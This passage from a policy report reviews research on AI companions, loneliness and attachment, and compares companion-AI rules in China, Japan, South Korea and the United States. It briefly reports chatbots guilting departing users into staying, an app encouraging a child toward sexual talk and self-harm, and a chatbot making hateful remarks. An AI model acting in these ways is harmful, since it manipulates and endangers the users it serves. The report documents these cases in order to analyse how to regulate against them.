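*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. People who increased their use of social chatbots later reported more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected predicted more chatbot use later, but chatbot use did not predict feeling less connected. The researchers call their analyses exploratory and urge caution. The relationship may run in both directions, since the scoping review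 of mental health harms cites a meta-analysis of 21 papers in which loneliness and chatbot use each predicted the other.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI and surveyed 439 of them again about 12 months later. Those who kept up intensive use reported less time with other people in person and lower wellbeing, but the links were weak. Use that was one standard deviation more intensive was associated with 0.17 standard deviations less face-to-face time, and each standard deviation of face-to-face time was associated with about 0.14 standard deviations more wellbeing. Multiplying the two gives a loss of about 0.02 standard deviations of wellbeing through reduced face-to-face time.

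Zhang and colleagues conclude that heavy users felt worse mainly because they lost face-to-face contact, but their figures suggest otherwise. The part of the association not explained by face-to-face time was about 0.06, more than twice the part that was, although it fell just short of statistical significance. They also measured face-to-face time only in the second survey, so people who already had little company may have turned to the chatbot more. And 63% of participants dropped out, and the most intensive users were less likely to return.

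### Who gets hurt or helped

Guingrich and Graziano's trial is one of the few that measured how human each user found the chatbot and then how they fared. Replika users who anthropomorphized it more reported that it had a bigger impact on their relationships with friends and family (a correlation of 0.52). The impact they reported was mostly good, though the researchers write in the abstract that this link "may be cause for concern". When the researchers counted whether the impact was good or bad, people who saw Replika as more human said it had helped them more, and the correlation rose from 0.61 after one week to 0.71 after three. Scores on a separate social health questionnaire were unrelated to anthropomorphism.

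Users who saw Replika as human thought it had improved their social lives, but the questionnaire didn't confirm it. Answering habits could explain some of this, because people who saw humanlike qualities in the word games also reported more impact from the games (0.33).

People who wanted company at the start of the trial anthropomorphized Replika more (0.40), but lonely people did not (0.03). The three-factor theory treats loneliness as one source of the need for company, but some lonely people have given up on company or distrust it. Similarly, Fraser and colleagues conclude from other research that loneliness is neither necessary nor sufficient for an intense bond with a chatbot.

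Results also conflict on whether vulnerable people do worse. Guingrich and Graziano found that 31 Replika users with more mental health problems, more loneliness and lower self-esteem reported no more impact than the other 47. With so few people, only a very large difference would have shown up. A study from the same Stanford lab as the Character.AI survey, described in ICT&health's *AI companions may deepen loneliness among vulnerable users*, found that intensive use was not in itself associated with poor wellbeing. Wellbeing was lower among people who used a chatbot mainly for companionship and had few human contacts.

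In the Chinese survey, the link between feeling satisfied by the AI and depending on it was stronger for lonelier users, but not significantly so when Liu and colleagues looked only at the five named companion apps. They also cite a large study of Japanese adults in which AI companion use was associated with higher wellbeing, most strongly among very lonely people.

The apparent contrast between American companions harming isolated people and Japanese ones helping them may reflect a cultural difference, but the studies also had different participants, products and measures, any of which could have produced it. Alternatively, lonely people in both countries may get some comfort from a chatbot while remaining less happy than people with friends.

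The trials described here recruited adults or university students, so evidence that adults were fine after a month with a warm chatbot doesn't show that a 13-year-old would be.

### Telling users that they are talking to an AI

Few users need a notice to know that a chatbot isn't a person. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment on political persuasion in which 98% of people who saw no label knew they had talked to an AI, compared with 99% of those who saw one. Nearly 30% of the unlabeled group wrongly remembered seeing a label.

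Users of companion apps also know that they are talking to an AI, and grow attached anyway. Participants in the British trial knew this too, but the warm versions still made them more inclined to believe that AI is conscious. A notice reading "This is an AI" doesn't contradict that belief. Frei and Sparzynski (2025), in *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won't Protect Users From AI Companions*, therefore want companies to tell users that companions have no consciousness and can't return their feelings.

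Reminding users that a chatbot isn't human might even harm them. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarizes an opinion paper by Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo. They argue that people confide in chatbots because a machine won't judge them or gossip, so a reminder could encourage the disclosure that leads to attachment. It could also sadden isolated people whose main source of support is the chatbot. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo fear that, in extreme cases, it could encourage a suicidal user who wants to join the chatbot in its world.

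Researchers disagree about when to remind users that a chatbot isn't human. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* suggests giving reminders during emotionally charged exchanges, and Frei and Sparzynski think lawmakers should consider limiting them to emotional or intimate conversations. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think reminders may be most dangerous at those moments. None of these papers tests the effect of timing. An experiment could randomly vary when reminders appear among people who already use companion chatbots, then measure their distress and attachment over several months.

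In the persuasion experiment, telling people that the chatbot was trying to persuade them did reduce persuasion. A notice that a companion's maker earns more when users stay longer might therefore affect attachment more than a notice that the companion is artificial. The experiment didn't test this, and people can resist an argument more easily than they can stop being fond of something.

### Acceptance and safety

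Companion AI can be accepted by a society and still harm many people, as happened with cigarettes. In Japan, the sociologist Masahiro Yamada surveyed 8,200 people aged 20 to 59. About one in six of those who used AI for personal purposes had at times thought they were in love with it, according to Asia Business Daily's *My Ideal Type Who Says What I Want to Hear*. This shows that attachment is fairly common among Japanese users, but not whether those users are lonelier, happier or unable to stop.

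Acceptance can increase total harm while the risk to each user falls. If companions were half as risky in one country as in another but four times as many people used them there, the first country would have twice as many victims.

Disapproval can do harm too. People who expect ridicule may hide their relationship with a chatbot, so friends don't notice when it goes wrong, and shame may make them feel more alone. *Human 2.0?*, a review of research on AI and wellbeing, describes a survey in which people who relied too much on AI friends were also lonelier and more afraid of social judgment. The fear may have come first, since a chatbot is easy to befriend for someone who fears being judged. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), one participant felt sad about confiding in an AI because "it feels like I have no one else". That person might have felt less sad where confiding in an AI was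 ordinary, or just as sad if the problem was having nobody else to talk to.

Stigma also complicates comparisons of harm between countries. People may hide their dependence where it is embarrassing, so a country that disapproves of companion AI could appear to have fewer dependent users than it does. Questionnaires on dependence need the same checks for equal meaning across languages as those on attitudes toward robots.

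None of the studies described here compares harm between East Asian and Western users. The British, American and Chinese studies measured attachment and dependence differently, so their results can't be combined to rank the three countries. The year-long study covered four countries, all Western, and reports its main results for all four together. *Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being* (2025) followed people in Japan for six months, but it concerned ChatGPT and had no foreign comparison group. None of the larger studies includes South Korea.

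Repeating the British trial in Tokyo, Seoul and Chicago would fill much of this gap. Researchers would compare warm and cold chatbots within each city, so a national habit of giving moderate or generous answers would affect both groups and largely cancel out. They could see whether the same humanlike behavior creates more attachment in one city than another, and whether the more attached users are worse off.

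## Rules on companion AI in China, Japan and South Korea

China has issued detailed rules for companion AI. South Korea has a general AI law that requires companies to tell people when a service uses generative AI. Japan relies mostly on soft law, meaning official guidance with no penalty for ignoring it.

China's rules are the Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued them with four other government bodies on April 10, 2026, and they took effect on July 15. The full translation by the Japanese law firm シティユーワ法律事務所, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), has 32 articles.

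### Which services the Chinese rules cover

The Measures apply to services that offer the public in China continuing emotional interaction with AI that simulates a person's personality, way of thinking and style of communication. This includes care, companionship and support provided through text, images, sound or video. Customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research are exempt only if they involve no continuing emotional interaction. A homework helper that a student confides in every night could therefore lose its exemption.

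The law firm Han Kun, in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (2026), treats the word "continuing" as the key to the definition. The Measures are meant for long-term companionship and don't cover a single exchange with a customer service bot, even if the bot is sympathetic. Han Kun also points out that the Measures don't target humanlike appearance or emotional expression as such. A chatbot may have a name, a warm manner and a life story, as long as the provider doesn't use them to manipulate people.

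The Measures don't specify how many days or messages make an interaction continuing, or when an interaction becomes emotional. While the rules were still a draft, the legal scholar Hong Yanqing proposed a test for the second question, which Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*, describe. A dialogue would count as emotional interaction if it met two of three conditions:

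- The system is actively recognizing the user's emotions.
- What it recognizes affects its replies.
- It has a structured empathetic style.

Under the draft's test, a general assistant that noticed a user was upset and softened its answer would have qualified. The current text adds the word "continuing", so one such answer no longer brings the whole assistant under the rules.

In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, the legal scholars 董 and 汪 (2026) suggest looking at the relationship instead. They would ask whether the system repeatedly interacts with the same person, adapts to that person's history, goes beyond the task to offer comfort or company, and exists mainly to build something like a human relationship. A service would not need to meet all four conditions. This is closer to how psychologists describe companions, but regulators would still have to decide how to treat an assistant that only some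 people use as a friend.

### Dependence and the two-hour reminder

Article 8 bans excessive catering to users of any age that induces emotional dependence or addiction and damages their real relationships. Translations differ on how much a regulator would have to prove. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) links the elements with "and", as the Japanese translation does, so dependence alone might not violate the article. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) uses "or", which would make each element a violation by itself. The Measures also don't define dependence, so it is unclear how the regulator would tell a dependent user from a devoted one.

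A separate clause of Article 8 prohibits emotional manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions against their own interests, such as spending more than they can afford. Article 10 prohibits providers from making it a goal of the service to replace social interaction, control users' psychology or induce addiction. Such a goal could be easier to prove than the effect on any particular user, since a company's internal documents may show that it designed the product to maximize time spent chatting.

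Providers must make clear to users that they are dealing with AI. If a user shows signs of excessive dependence, the provider must display a pop-up or similar notice that the content comes from an AI. Han Kun expects that people who clearly know they are talking to a machine will be much less likely to become dependent. The British trial of warm and cold chatbots doesn't support this, because participants knew they were talking to an AI and still became attached.

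Every user must also get a time reminder after each two hours of continuous use. Someone who chats with a companion for ten minutes twenty times a day would spend more than three hours with it without seeing the reminder, and the Measures don't specify how long a break must be to reset the two-hour count. In the British trial, much shorter sessions were enough to create attachment. The reminder seems better suited to games, which people often play for hours at a stretch.

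Article 19 may be more useful. When a user asks to leave by closing a window, speaking or typing a keyword, the service must stop promptly and may not obstruct the user by continuing the conversation. In *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (Legal Affairs Reference, 2026), the researcher Xin Yanyan cites foreign research in which chatbots made departing users feel guilty to keep them talking. A ban on that tactic addresses product design, and an inspector could check compliance in a few minutes.

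### Minors, older people and users in crisis

Providers may not offer minors virtual partners, virtual relatives or other virtual intimate relationships, even with a parent's consent. They need the consent of a parent or guardian to offer other humanlike services to children under 14. A 15-year-old may therefore talk to a virtual tutor with a personality, but not to a virtual girlfriend or grandmother.

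Providers must take effective steps to identify minors and move them to a "minor mode", which includes reminders of reality and time limits. Parents must be able to receive safety alerts, see a summary of their child's use, block particular characters and restrict spending. Users wrongly classified as minors must have a way to appeal.

For older people, the Measures require guidance on healthy use, prominent safety warnings and prompt answers to requests for help. They also encourage companies to develop companionship for older people and services for children and people with special needs.

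If a user shows extreme emotions, the provider's chatbot must respond with calming content and encourage the user to seek help. If the provider finds that a user clearly faces a major financial loss or a threat to life, such as self-harm or suicide, it must intervene and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. This duty also covers adults, so Article 12 requires providers to ask users for a contact when they register.

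This could save lives, since many people in crisis tell a chatbot things that their families don't know. It could also discourage some of them from confiding in the chatbot, because they are afraid of the person whose number they had to enter. The Measures tell providers to protect users' privacy while identifying risks, but don't explain how to do both. Xin writes that the rules will have to keep addressing, in practice, how to balance users' autonomy with necessary protection.

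### Assessments, app stores and fines

A provider must carry out a safety assessment and send a report to the provincial internet regulator when it launches a humanlike service or adds a humanlike feature to an existing product. It must also do so when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, when new technology changes the service substantially, or when there are risks to national security or the public interest. Small services are therefore not exempt, and the user thresholds mainly affect existing services as they grow.

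The assessment covers the handling of training data, responses to users in crisis, protection of minors and older people, and complaints. The provider must also report how many users it has, how old they are and how long they use the service. Provincial regulators review the reports every year and can inspect a provider that failed to carry out an assessment.

App stores must check that an app offering these services has completed its assessment and filings. If an app breaks the rules, the store must refuse to list it, attach a warning, suspend it or remove it. This lets the regulator supervise a few large companies instead of every small developer.

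The fines are low, with a maximum of 200,000 yuan, or about $30,000 according to Latham & Watkins. Where other laws already provide a penalty, authorities apply those laws. Otherwise they start with a warning or public criticism and an order to correct the problem, and can require the provider to suspend new registrations. If the provider refuses or the case is serious, they can order it to stop the service and fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The fine rises to between 100,000 and 200,000 yuan if the violation endangered people's life or health and caused harm.

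Such a fine would have little effect on a large company, but an order to stop the service or removal from the app stores could put a small company out of business. China's Personal Information Protection Law allows much larger fines, up to 50 million yuan or 5% of annual turnover for serious violations, and these could apply to a companion app that misused private conversations.

### What changed from the draft

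The Cyberspace Administration of China (国家互联网信息办公室, 2025) published draft rules on companion AI on December 27, 2025 and took comments until January 25, 2026. The final version covers fewer services and relaxes several duties, but has stricter rules on minors and adds fines.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | Final Measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | Emotional interaction with an AI that simulates a personality | Only continuing emotional interaction, with a list of exclusions |
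| Inducing dependence | Forbidden as a design goal | Forbidden as a goal and as a practice |
| Virtual partners for minors | Legal with a guardian's consent | Illegal |
| Virtual relatives for older people | Illegal | No specific ban |
| User threatens suicide | A human takes over the chat and the provider contacts a guardian or emergency contact | The provider intervenes and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
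| Two hours of continuous use | Reminder to pause | Reminder to watch the time |
| Using chats to train models | Separate consent for all chat data | Separate consent only for sensitive personal information |
| Fines under the rules themselves | None | Up to 200,000 yuan |

The narrower scope addresses a complaint about the draft. 贾 and 龙 (2026), in *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评*, thought "emotional interaction" needed clarification. Singer and Sheehan noted that the draft's definition could fit nearly every public chatbot, and doubted the regulator would impose such heavy duties on the whole industry after spending three years trying to make compliance easier.

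They also expected the regulator to soften or remove the rule on training data. Chinese companies could previously train on conversations unless the user opted out, and almost all did. Having to ask every user for permission would have deprived them of much of this data while they were trying to catch up with American companies. The final rule protects only sensitive information, which in Chinese law includes health records and religious beliefs. Someone's account of their depression probably qualifies, but their complaints about a boyfriend may not, and a company would have to tell the two apart in millions of chats.

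The human takeover would have been expensive because providers would have needed trained staff at all hours. Singer and Sheehan also cite the scholar Jeremy Daum's objection that a stranger suddenly appearing in a conversation the user thought was private could make a crisis worse.

The regulator also dropped a requirement that providers report to the authorities after restricting or suspending a user who posed a major safety concern. The final version requires providers to act on serious risks in the service and keep records. Dropping the reporting requirement matters for privacy because, under the draft, a conversation with an AI companion could have led to a government file on the user.

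Dropping the ban on virtual relatives for older people is consistent with encouraging companionship for them. An old man whose son has died may find comfort in a simulation of his son, but the simulation could also be used very effectively to sell him things. Regulators now have to handle such cases under the general ban on emotional manipulation.

董 and 汪 point out that Article 3 of the final version gives equal weight to development and safety, wording the draft lacked. This suggests that concern for the industry influenced the changes. The ban on virtual partners for minors, however, made the rules stricter, perhaps because companies lose less from excluding children than from losing training data, and few people would publicly defend selling romantic companions to 13-year-olds.

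### Criticism from Chinese scholars

董 and 汪 have two main criticisms apart from the vague definition. One is that the Measures don't distinguish a company that runs a companion app from a company that supplies the underlying model. The supplier may not know what its customers are building. They propose that the supplier should be responsible for harm from an app only if it knew or should have known about the use and failed to impose reasonable limits.

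They also criticize the Measures for identifying vulnerable people only by age, so that a healthy 70-year-old gets special protection while a 30-year-old with psychosis doesn't. They would add mental condition to the criteria and have providers assess users before unlocking features such as customized romantic partners, much as Chinese financial firms must check that an investment suits the customer. Users could contest the result, and providers would generally adjust the service rather than refuse it.

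This would match the protection better to the risk, but studies of attachment don't yet show which adults a screening test should identify. Loneliness, the most obvious candidate, predicts harm in some studies and not in others. The test would also require a companion company to collect information about people's mental health, which is among the most sensitive data it could hold.

In Economic Daily's *AI拟人化互动迎来新规范* (2026), Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, described the Measures as a framework of principles and called for measurable thresholds that vary with the risk level, setting and type of user. China often supplies such details through technical standards, which companies treat as a guide to compliance. Singer and Sheehan report that the national cybersecurity standards committee had already asked for submissions on a standard for these services by February. In July, an official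 at the China Electronics Standardization Institute was still calling for work on supporting standards.

Yao Rong, a professor of education in Shanghai, points out in People's Daily Overseas Edition's *给“AI陪伴”划定安全边界* (2026) that a company can install pop-ups and a mode for minors and still build a product that keeps people talking. Yao wants regulators to look at whether the design encourages dependence and whether the company acts effectively when it finds a risk.

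In late June, a Chinese company took more than 13,000 orders for a full-size humanoid robot before its launch event had finished, according to 法治日报's *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法》施行 “机械陪伴者”如何通过伦理安全关* (2026). The law professor Zhang Li told the newspaper that companion robots still need more detailed standards, liability rules and enforcement. Zhang wants cameras and microphones to show clearly when they are on, and advertisers to stop promising that a robot can cure loneliness or replace family affection. The Measures already cover robots that offer continuing emotional interaction, but they don't address the risk of a robot falling on its owner.

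### What companies did

In June 2025, before the Measures existed, Chinese regulators summoned the company behind the companion app Zhumengdao for a formal warning interview, after reports that the app had drawn a 10-year-old girl into sexual conversations and encouraged her to cut her wrist. 董 and 汪 give this as the main Chinese example of the dangers. Article 29 of the Measures now provides for such interviews.

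Since April, the most visible effect of the rules has been large companies withdrawing features, mostly before the rules took effect. In June, Tencent removed custom agents, which let users create a character with a fixed personality and manner of speaking, from its Yuanbao assistant. Alibaba announced on July 4 that its assistant, Qwen, would disable humanlike and user-made agents on July 10, and ByteDance ended Doubao's agents on July 15. According to ChinaTechNews' *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (2026), ByteDance attributed the change to "product function adjustments", but Chinese state media linked it to the new rules.

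Closing these features was probably cheaper than complying. An assistant with hundreds of millions of users earns little extra from the minority who use it as a partner, while keeping the features could have meant adding emergency contacts, age checks and crisis intervention to the whole product. ByteDance directed users to another of its apps, which specializes in AI characters and stories. The law professor Angela Zhang therefore doubts the rules will do much to stop the development of AI companions, according to ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026).

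The closures hurt some of the people the rules were supposed to protect. ABC News describes Li Linlin, a 24-year-old who had exchanged about 700,000 words with an AI boyfriend over two years and cried for days after losing him. Others deleted the apps in protest, or tried to recreate their companions by uploading old chats elsewhere. The Measures require providers to announce the end of a service in advance where possible, but set no minimum notice. Qwen's users had six days' notice. A longer notice period and an easy way to export conversations would cost companies little, and the Measures already give users the right to copy their chat records.

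Specialist apps have tightened access instead. People's Daily Overseas Edition found that EVE, MoMood and other platforms now require adults to enter their name, identity number and an emergency contact's phone number. Some platforms lock minors out from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., which the Measures don't require. Companies may be copying China's rules on video games, or interpreting the Measures cautiously while the standards remain unclear.

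These early accounts mostly describe voluntary changes, not penalties. When a company removes a feature voluntarily, regulators don't rule on whether it was legal, so it is hard to judge how strictly they will interpret the vaguer articles, especially the ban on inducing dependence.

### Why China acted

A regulatory official said the rules aim to promote the healthy development of these services and to protect national security, the public interest and people's lawful rights. Most Chinese regulations have similar aims. The more specific concern was emotional dependence, above all among children. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors by the China Youth and Children Research Center, in which over 60% had used AI. More than a fifth said they preferred talking only to AI.

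Economic Daily reports that the Tencent Research Institute asked 2,903 internet users aged 18 to 40 what they do with thoughts that are hard to tell anyone. About 56% said they would confide in an AI and 14% in a person. The figures show that people find chatbots easy to talk to, which could help someone with a shameful secret, but not that these people have stopped confiding in friends about other things.

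Singer and Sheehan found that Chinese policy discussions also often cited the death of Sewell Setzer, an American teenager who had used Character.AI. China already had similar rules that limit how long minors can play video games and require mobile internet providers to offer a minor mode. But the government also wants the industry to grow. A 2025 State Council document called for faster development of AI products for companionship.

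Some users suspect the rules are also meant to get young women to marry and have children instead of talking to virtual boyfriends. One young woman told ABC News that any app absorbing enough to put women off having children gets banned. Officials have not given this as a reason, and the Measures let adults have virtual partners, which is hard to reconcile with a serious attempt to raise the birth rate. But the rules treat damage to real relationships as a harm in itself, even if the user is happy.

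Culture influences the Chinese rules through ideas about society and the state, though none of the official reasons concerns how readily Chinese people see machines as human. *价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026), a comparison with American law based on the draft, argues that American laws leave the relationship to the user's choice and intervene mainly to prevent suicide and self-harm. The Chinese approach treats users as vulnerable and their relationships as a matter of public concern. Training data must also conform to "core socialist values". The draft called for it to reflect traditional Chinese culture as well, but the final version omits this.

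### Japan

Japan's AI Promotion Act, which parliament passed in May 2025, has no provisions on companion AI. It created a strategy headquarters under the prime minister and requires the government to draw up a national AI plan. Companies are supposed to cooperate with government policy. Officials can investigate cases in which AI has violated people's rights and then offer guidance or advice, but they cannot impose penalties or order a service to close.

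The AI Guidelines for Business, which the industry and communications ministries first published in 2024, give more detailed advice. They advise companies not to create systems intended to improperly manipulate people's decisions or emotions, and to guard against excessive reliance on AI. They give automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer uncritically, as an example. Emotional dependence on a companion is a different problem, because the person may know that its advice is poor.

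General laws, including those on privacy and consumer protection, still apply to companion apps. Since 2019, for example, Japan's Consumer Contract Act has let people cancel some contracts if a seller took advantage of their romantic feelings. The customer must have lacked social experience and wrongly believed that the feelings were mutual, and the seller must have warned that the relationship would end without the purchase. Lawmakers had human swindlers in mind, so it is uncertain whether a court would apply the rule to a chatbot that begs a user to renew a subscription.

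When the government proposed the AI Promotion Act, it argued that Japan was behind other countries in developing and using AI, and that many Japanese people were anxious about it. Attitudes to machines therefore played a part, but officials cited people's fears, not the affinity with robots that the official image of Japan as a robot nation would suggest. The government believed that existing laws could deal with most of the risks and that a light law would encourage companies to invest.

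### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which parliament passed in December 2024, took effect on January 22, 2026. Companies that offer generative AI must tell users in advance that the service uses AI, and must label its output. The Act imposes heavier duties for "high-impact" AI in areas such as health care, hiring and lending, and for very large models. A company that offers a companion chatbot would normally only have to notify users and label the output.

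Like other notices that a chatbot is an AI, these probably do little about attachment. The Act has no equivalent of the Chinese articles on dependence, virtual partners for minors or emergency contacts. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

Korea's best-known enforcement case came five years earlier, under its privacy law. In December 2020 the startup Scatter Lab released Iruda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old female student, which attracted about 750,000 users within weeks. Some users boasted online about getting it to talk about sex, and Iruda made hateful remarks about lesbians and other minorities. Scatter Lab suspended the chatbot in January 2021.

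Scatter Lab had built Iruda with private messages from KakaoTalk, Korea's main messaging service. People had uploaded their chats to two of the company's other apps, one of which analyzed couples' messages for signs of affection, but they had not properly agreed to have them used in a chatbot. In April 2021 the Personal Information Protection Commission ordered the company to pay 103.3 million won, then about $93,000. It also found that Scatter Lab had collected data from children under 14 without their parents' consent.

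Scatter Lab's payment was more than three times the maximum fine under the AI Basic Act and about three times the maximum under the Chinese Measures. A privacy regulator can therefore penalize a companion company more heavily than laws written for AI allow. But privacy law covers only the misuse of data. If Scatter Lab had obtained proper consent, the commission would have had no reason to object to Iruda's personality or to how attached people became to it. The company released a new version of Iruda in 2022 and later launched Zeta, the companion app that earns most of its money in Japan.

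The stated purposes of South Korea's AI Basic Act are to protect people's rights and dignity, improve their quality of life and strengthen the country's competitiveness. Its purpose clause mentions neither animism nor any Korean attitude to machines. Recent concern in South Korea about teenagers and people in their twenties spending too long with companion apps is much closer to China's reasons for regulating, but the Act predates that concern.

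## Rules on companion AI in the United States and Europe

The United States has no federal law on companion AI, so the rules come from the states. New York's law was the first to take effect, in November 2025. By September 2026 twelve states had passed companion chatbot laws, which specifically cover AI that forms or simulates relationships with users. The European Union has no such law and relies on general rules about AI, personal data and consumer protection.

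### Locks, relationships and accountability

Fraser and colleagues sort the measures into three groups. "Locks and blocks" keep certain people, usually children, away from a chatbot, or stop it from producing certain content, such as encouragement of suicide. Relational measures try to change how the user and the chatbot relate, for example by reminding the user that the chatbot is a machine. Accountability measures make the provider answer to others, such as a regulator, an auditor or a court.

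Filters work best when the harm is visible in a single message. But dependence can build up over hundreds of messages that are each harmless, and a filter would not flag a chatbot telling a lonely teenager "I missed you today".

Fraser and colleagues compared the early American laws with Australia's online safety code and OpenAI's own policies and found gaps in each. Australian providers must assess whether their systems could produce restricted material such as pornography, check users' ages if the risk is high, and report to the regulator every year. Penalties for violations can reach A$49.9 million, but the code contains few relational measures. OpenAI's relational measures are the most developed of the three. For instance, ChatGPT can move a severely distressed user to a less emotive model, but no outsider can make OpenAI keep that policy.

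### The 2025 laws in New York and California

*N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* prohibits offering an AI companion without a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring the user to a crisis service. Providers must also tell users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and every three hours after that.

California's law took effect in January 2026 and requires a similar crisis protocol but weaker notices. A provider has to tell adults that the chatbot is artificial only if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. If the provider knows that a user is a minor, it must always tell them that the chatbot is artificial, remind them to take a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. From July 2027 it must also report each year how many users it referred to crisis services.

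California and New York define a companion differently. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) covers a system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and can meet a user's social needs, "including by exhibiting anthropomorphic features" and sustaining a relationship. This definition depends on what the chatbot can do, not on what the company intended it for. California exempts bots "used only for" purposes such as customer service and productivity, while New York exempts tools "primarily designed and marketed for" efficiency, research or technical help. Fraser and colleagues conclude that California's law applies to ChatGPT and that New York's may not. The difference matters because Adam Raine, the teenager whose death prompted much of the later legislation, was using ChatGPT.

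In California, anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. In New York, the attorney general enforces the law, and the fines go to a suicide prevention fund, according to WSKG (2025). Fraser and colleagues write that victims can sue in New York too, but only California seems to allow this.

### Twelve states

Legislators introduced about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states in 2026, according to a later count by the Future of Privacy Forum. Only New York, California and Hawaii had companion chatbot laws in force by September. The other laws, in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington, take effect in 2027. The table draws on the comparison by Tobey and colleagues, which predates New York's second law.

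| Subject | Common rule | Stricter or looser versions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which bots | Bots with anthropomorphic features that sustain a relationship | Any bot that simulates human conversation (Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska) |
| Disclosure | Tell users that they are talking to an AI | The bot may not claim to be human to anyone (Washington) |
| Minors | Reasonable measures against sexual content, manipulation and dependence, plus parental controls | No special rules (New York, Rhode Island) |
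| Age | Duties apply if the provider knows, or has reason to know, that the user is a minor | The provider must estimate users' ages (Colorado, and Georgia in some cases) |
| Crises | Detect suicidal statements and refer the user to help | Escalate repeated or severe cases (Colorado, Georgia, Oregon) |

The broader definition in five states avoids arguments about whether a chatbot is humanlike enough to count. The drawback is that companies with quite impersonal products must comply too, although nearly all the laws exempt business tools. Oregon requires providers to use clinical best practices when a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral. Tobey and colleagues name Hawaii as the only other state whose law refers even indirectly to clinical practice, but California's 2025 law uses the same phrase as Hawaii's, "evidence-based methods", for measuring suicidal thoughts.

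Most states require providers to take reasonable measures, but Connecticut sets a much harder test. It forbids offering a companion to minors if the provider could reasonably foresee that it "is capable of" certain harmful exchanges. A large language model can produce almost anything if a user tries hard enough, so few providers could be sure of passing. California's legislature passed a bill with a similar test in 2025. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026), Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it because it might lead to a total ban on these products for minors, who he believed need to learn to use AI safely.

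Oregon and Washington, like California, let injured users sue. In other states the attorney general usually enforces the rules, so a family's chances of compensation depend on where it lives.

### New York's ban on humanlike features for minors

On October 28, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a second New York law, which bans twelve "unsafe" chatbot features for users under 18 from January 1, 2027. The legislature passed it unanimously, according to the Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigned for the law. *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (New York State Senate, 2026) lists the features, which are grouped here by subject.

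| Concern | What a chatbot may not do with a minor |
| --- | --- |
| Seeming human | Suggest that it is a real or fictional character that is human, alive or has human emotions |
| | State or imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or authority over them |
| | Present output as its personal opinions or emotional appeals |
| | Deceive minors about its mechanical, non-sentient nature |
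| | Use any other feature simulating companionship that the attorney general adds by regulation |
| Attachment | Flatter the user |
| | Bring up the user's emotions unprompted |
| | Use personal or health information from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours ago |
| | Encourage secrecy, isolation or avoiding help |
| | Put engagement ahead of its safety guardrails |
| Content | Promote suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse |
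| | Produce sexually explicit material |

Ten of New York's twelve rules are relational measures as Fraser and colleagues define them, and five directly restrict anthropomorphic design. The bans cover much of what the warm chatbots did in the British experiment, which is good reason to expect the rules to reduce attachment. The experiment is much weaker evidence that they will make teenagers safer, because its participants were adults and their mental health did not change on average.

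The law covers any generative AI system that provides "ongoing, adaptive responses" in conversation, which includes ChatGPT. Customer service bots and research tools are exempt only if they can't respond on other topics. A provider may offer the banned features only after verifying by an approved method that the user is an adult. An adult who refuses an age check should therefore get the same restricted chatbot as a child. Users can't pass the check by stating that they are over 18. The provider must offer at least one method that needs no government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the provider.

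The bans, read literally, cover some harmless uses. A chatbot that plays Abraham Lincoln in a history lesson suggests that it is a human character. One that calls itself a student's tutor implies a professional relationship, and it couldn't make use of the student having mentioned being dyslexic the day before. The Business Council, a New York business lobby, objected in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier version of the bill would effectively bar minors from educational and general-purpose tools. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The attorney general can clarify some of this through regulations, but companies have only two months to prepare.

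The first draft, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), would have stopped chatbots from calling themselves "I", "my" or "me". It would also have let injured people sue, with a presumption that a chatbot that encouraged self-harm had contributed to it. Legislators dropped both provisions, so only the attorney general can enforce the final law, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. But they extended the ban on flattery from cases where it took priority over the user's safety to all cases, so telling a 12-year-old that their poem is wonderful could be a violation.

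Teenagers who already have an AI companion may lose it on New Year's Day, or find its personality and memory gone. Fraser and colleagues recommend gradual changes with adequate notice, because users grieved when Replika and OpenAI abruptly made their chatbots less affectionate. New York's law does not provide for a gradual transition.

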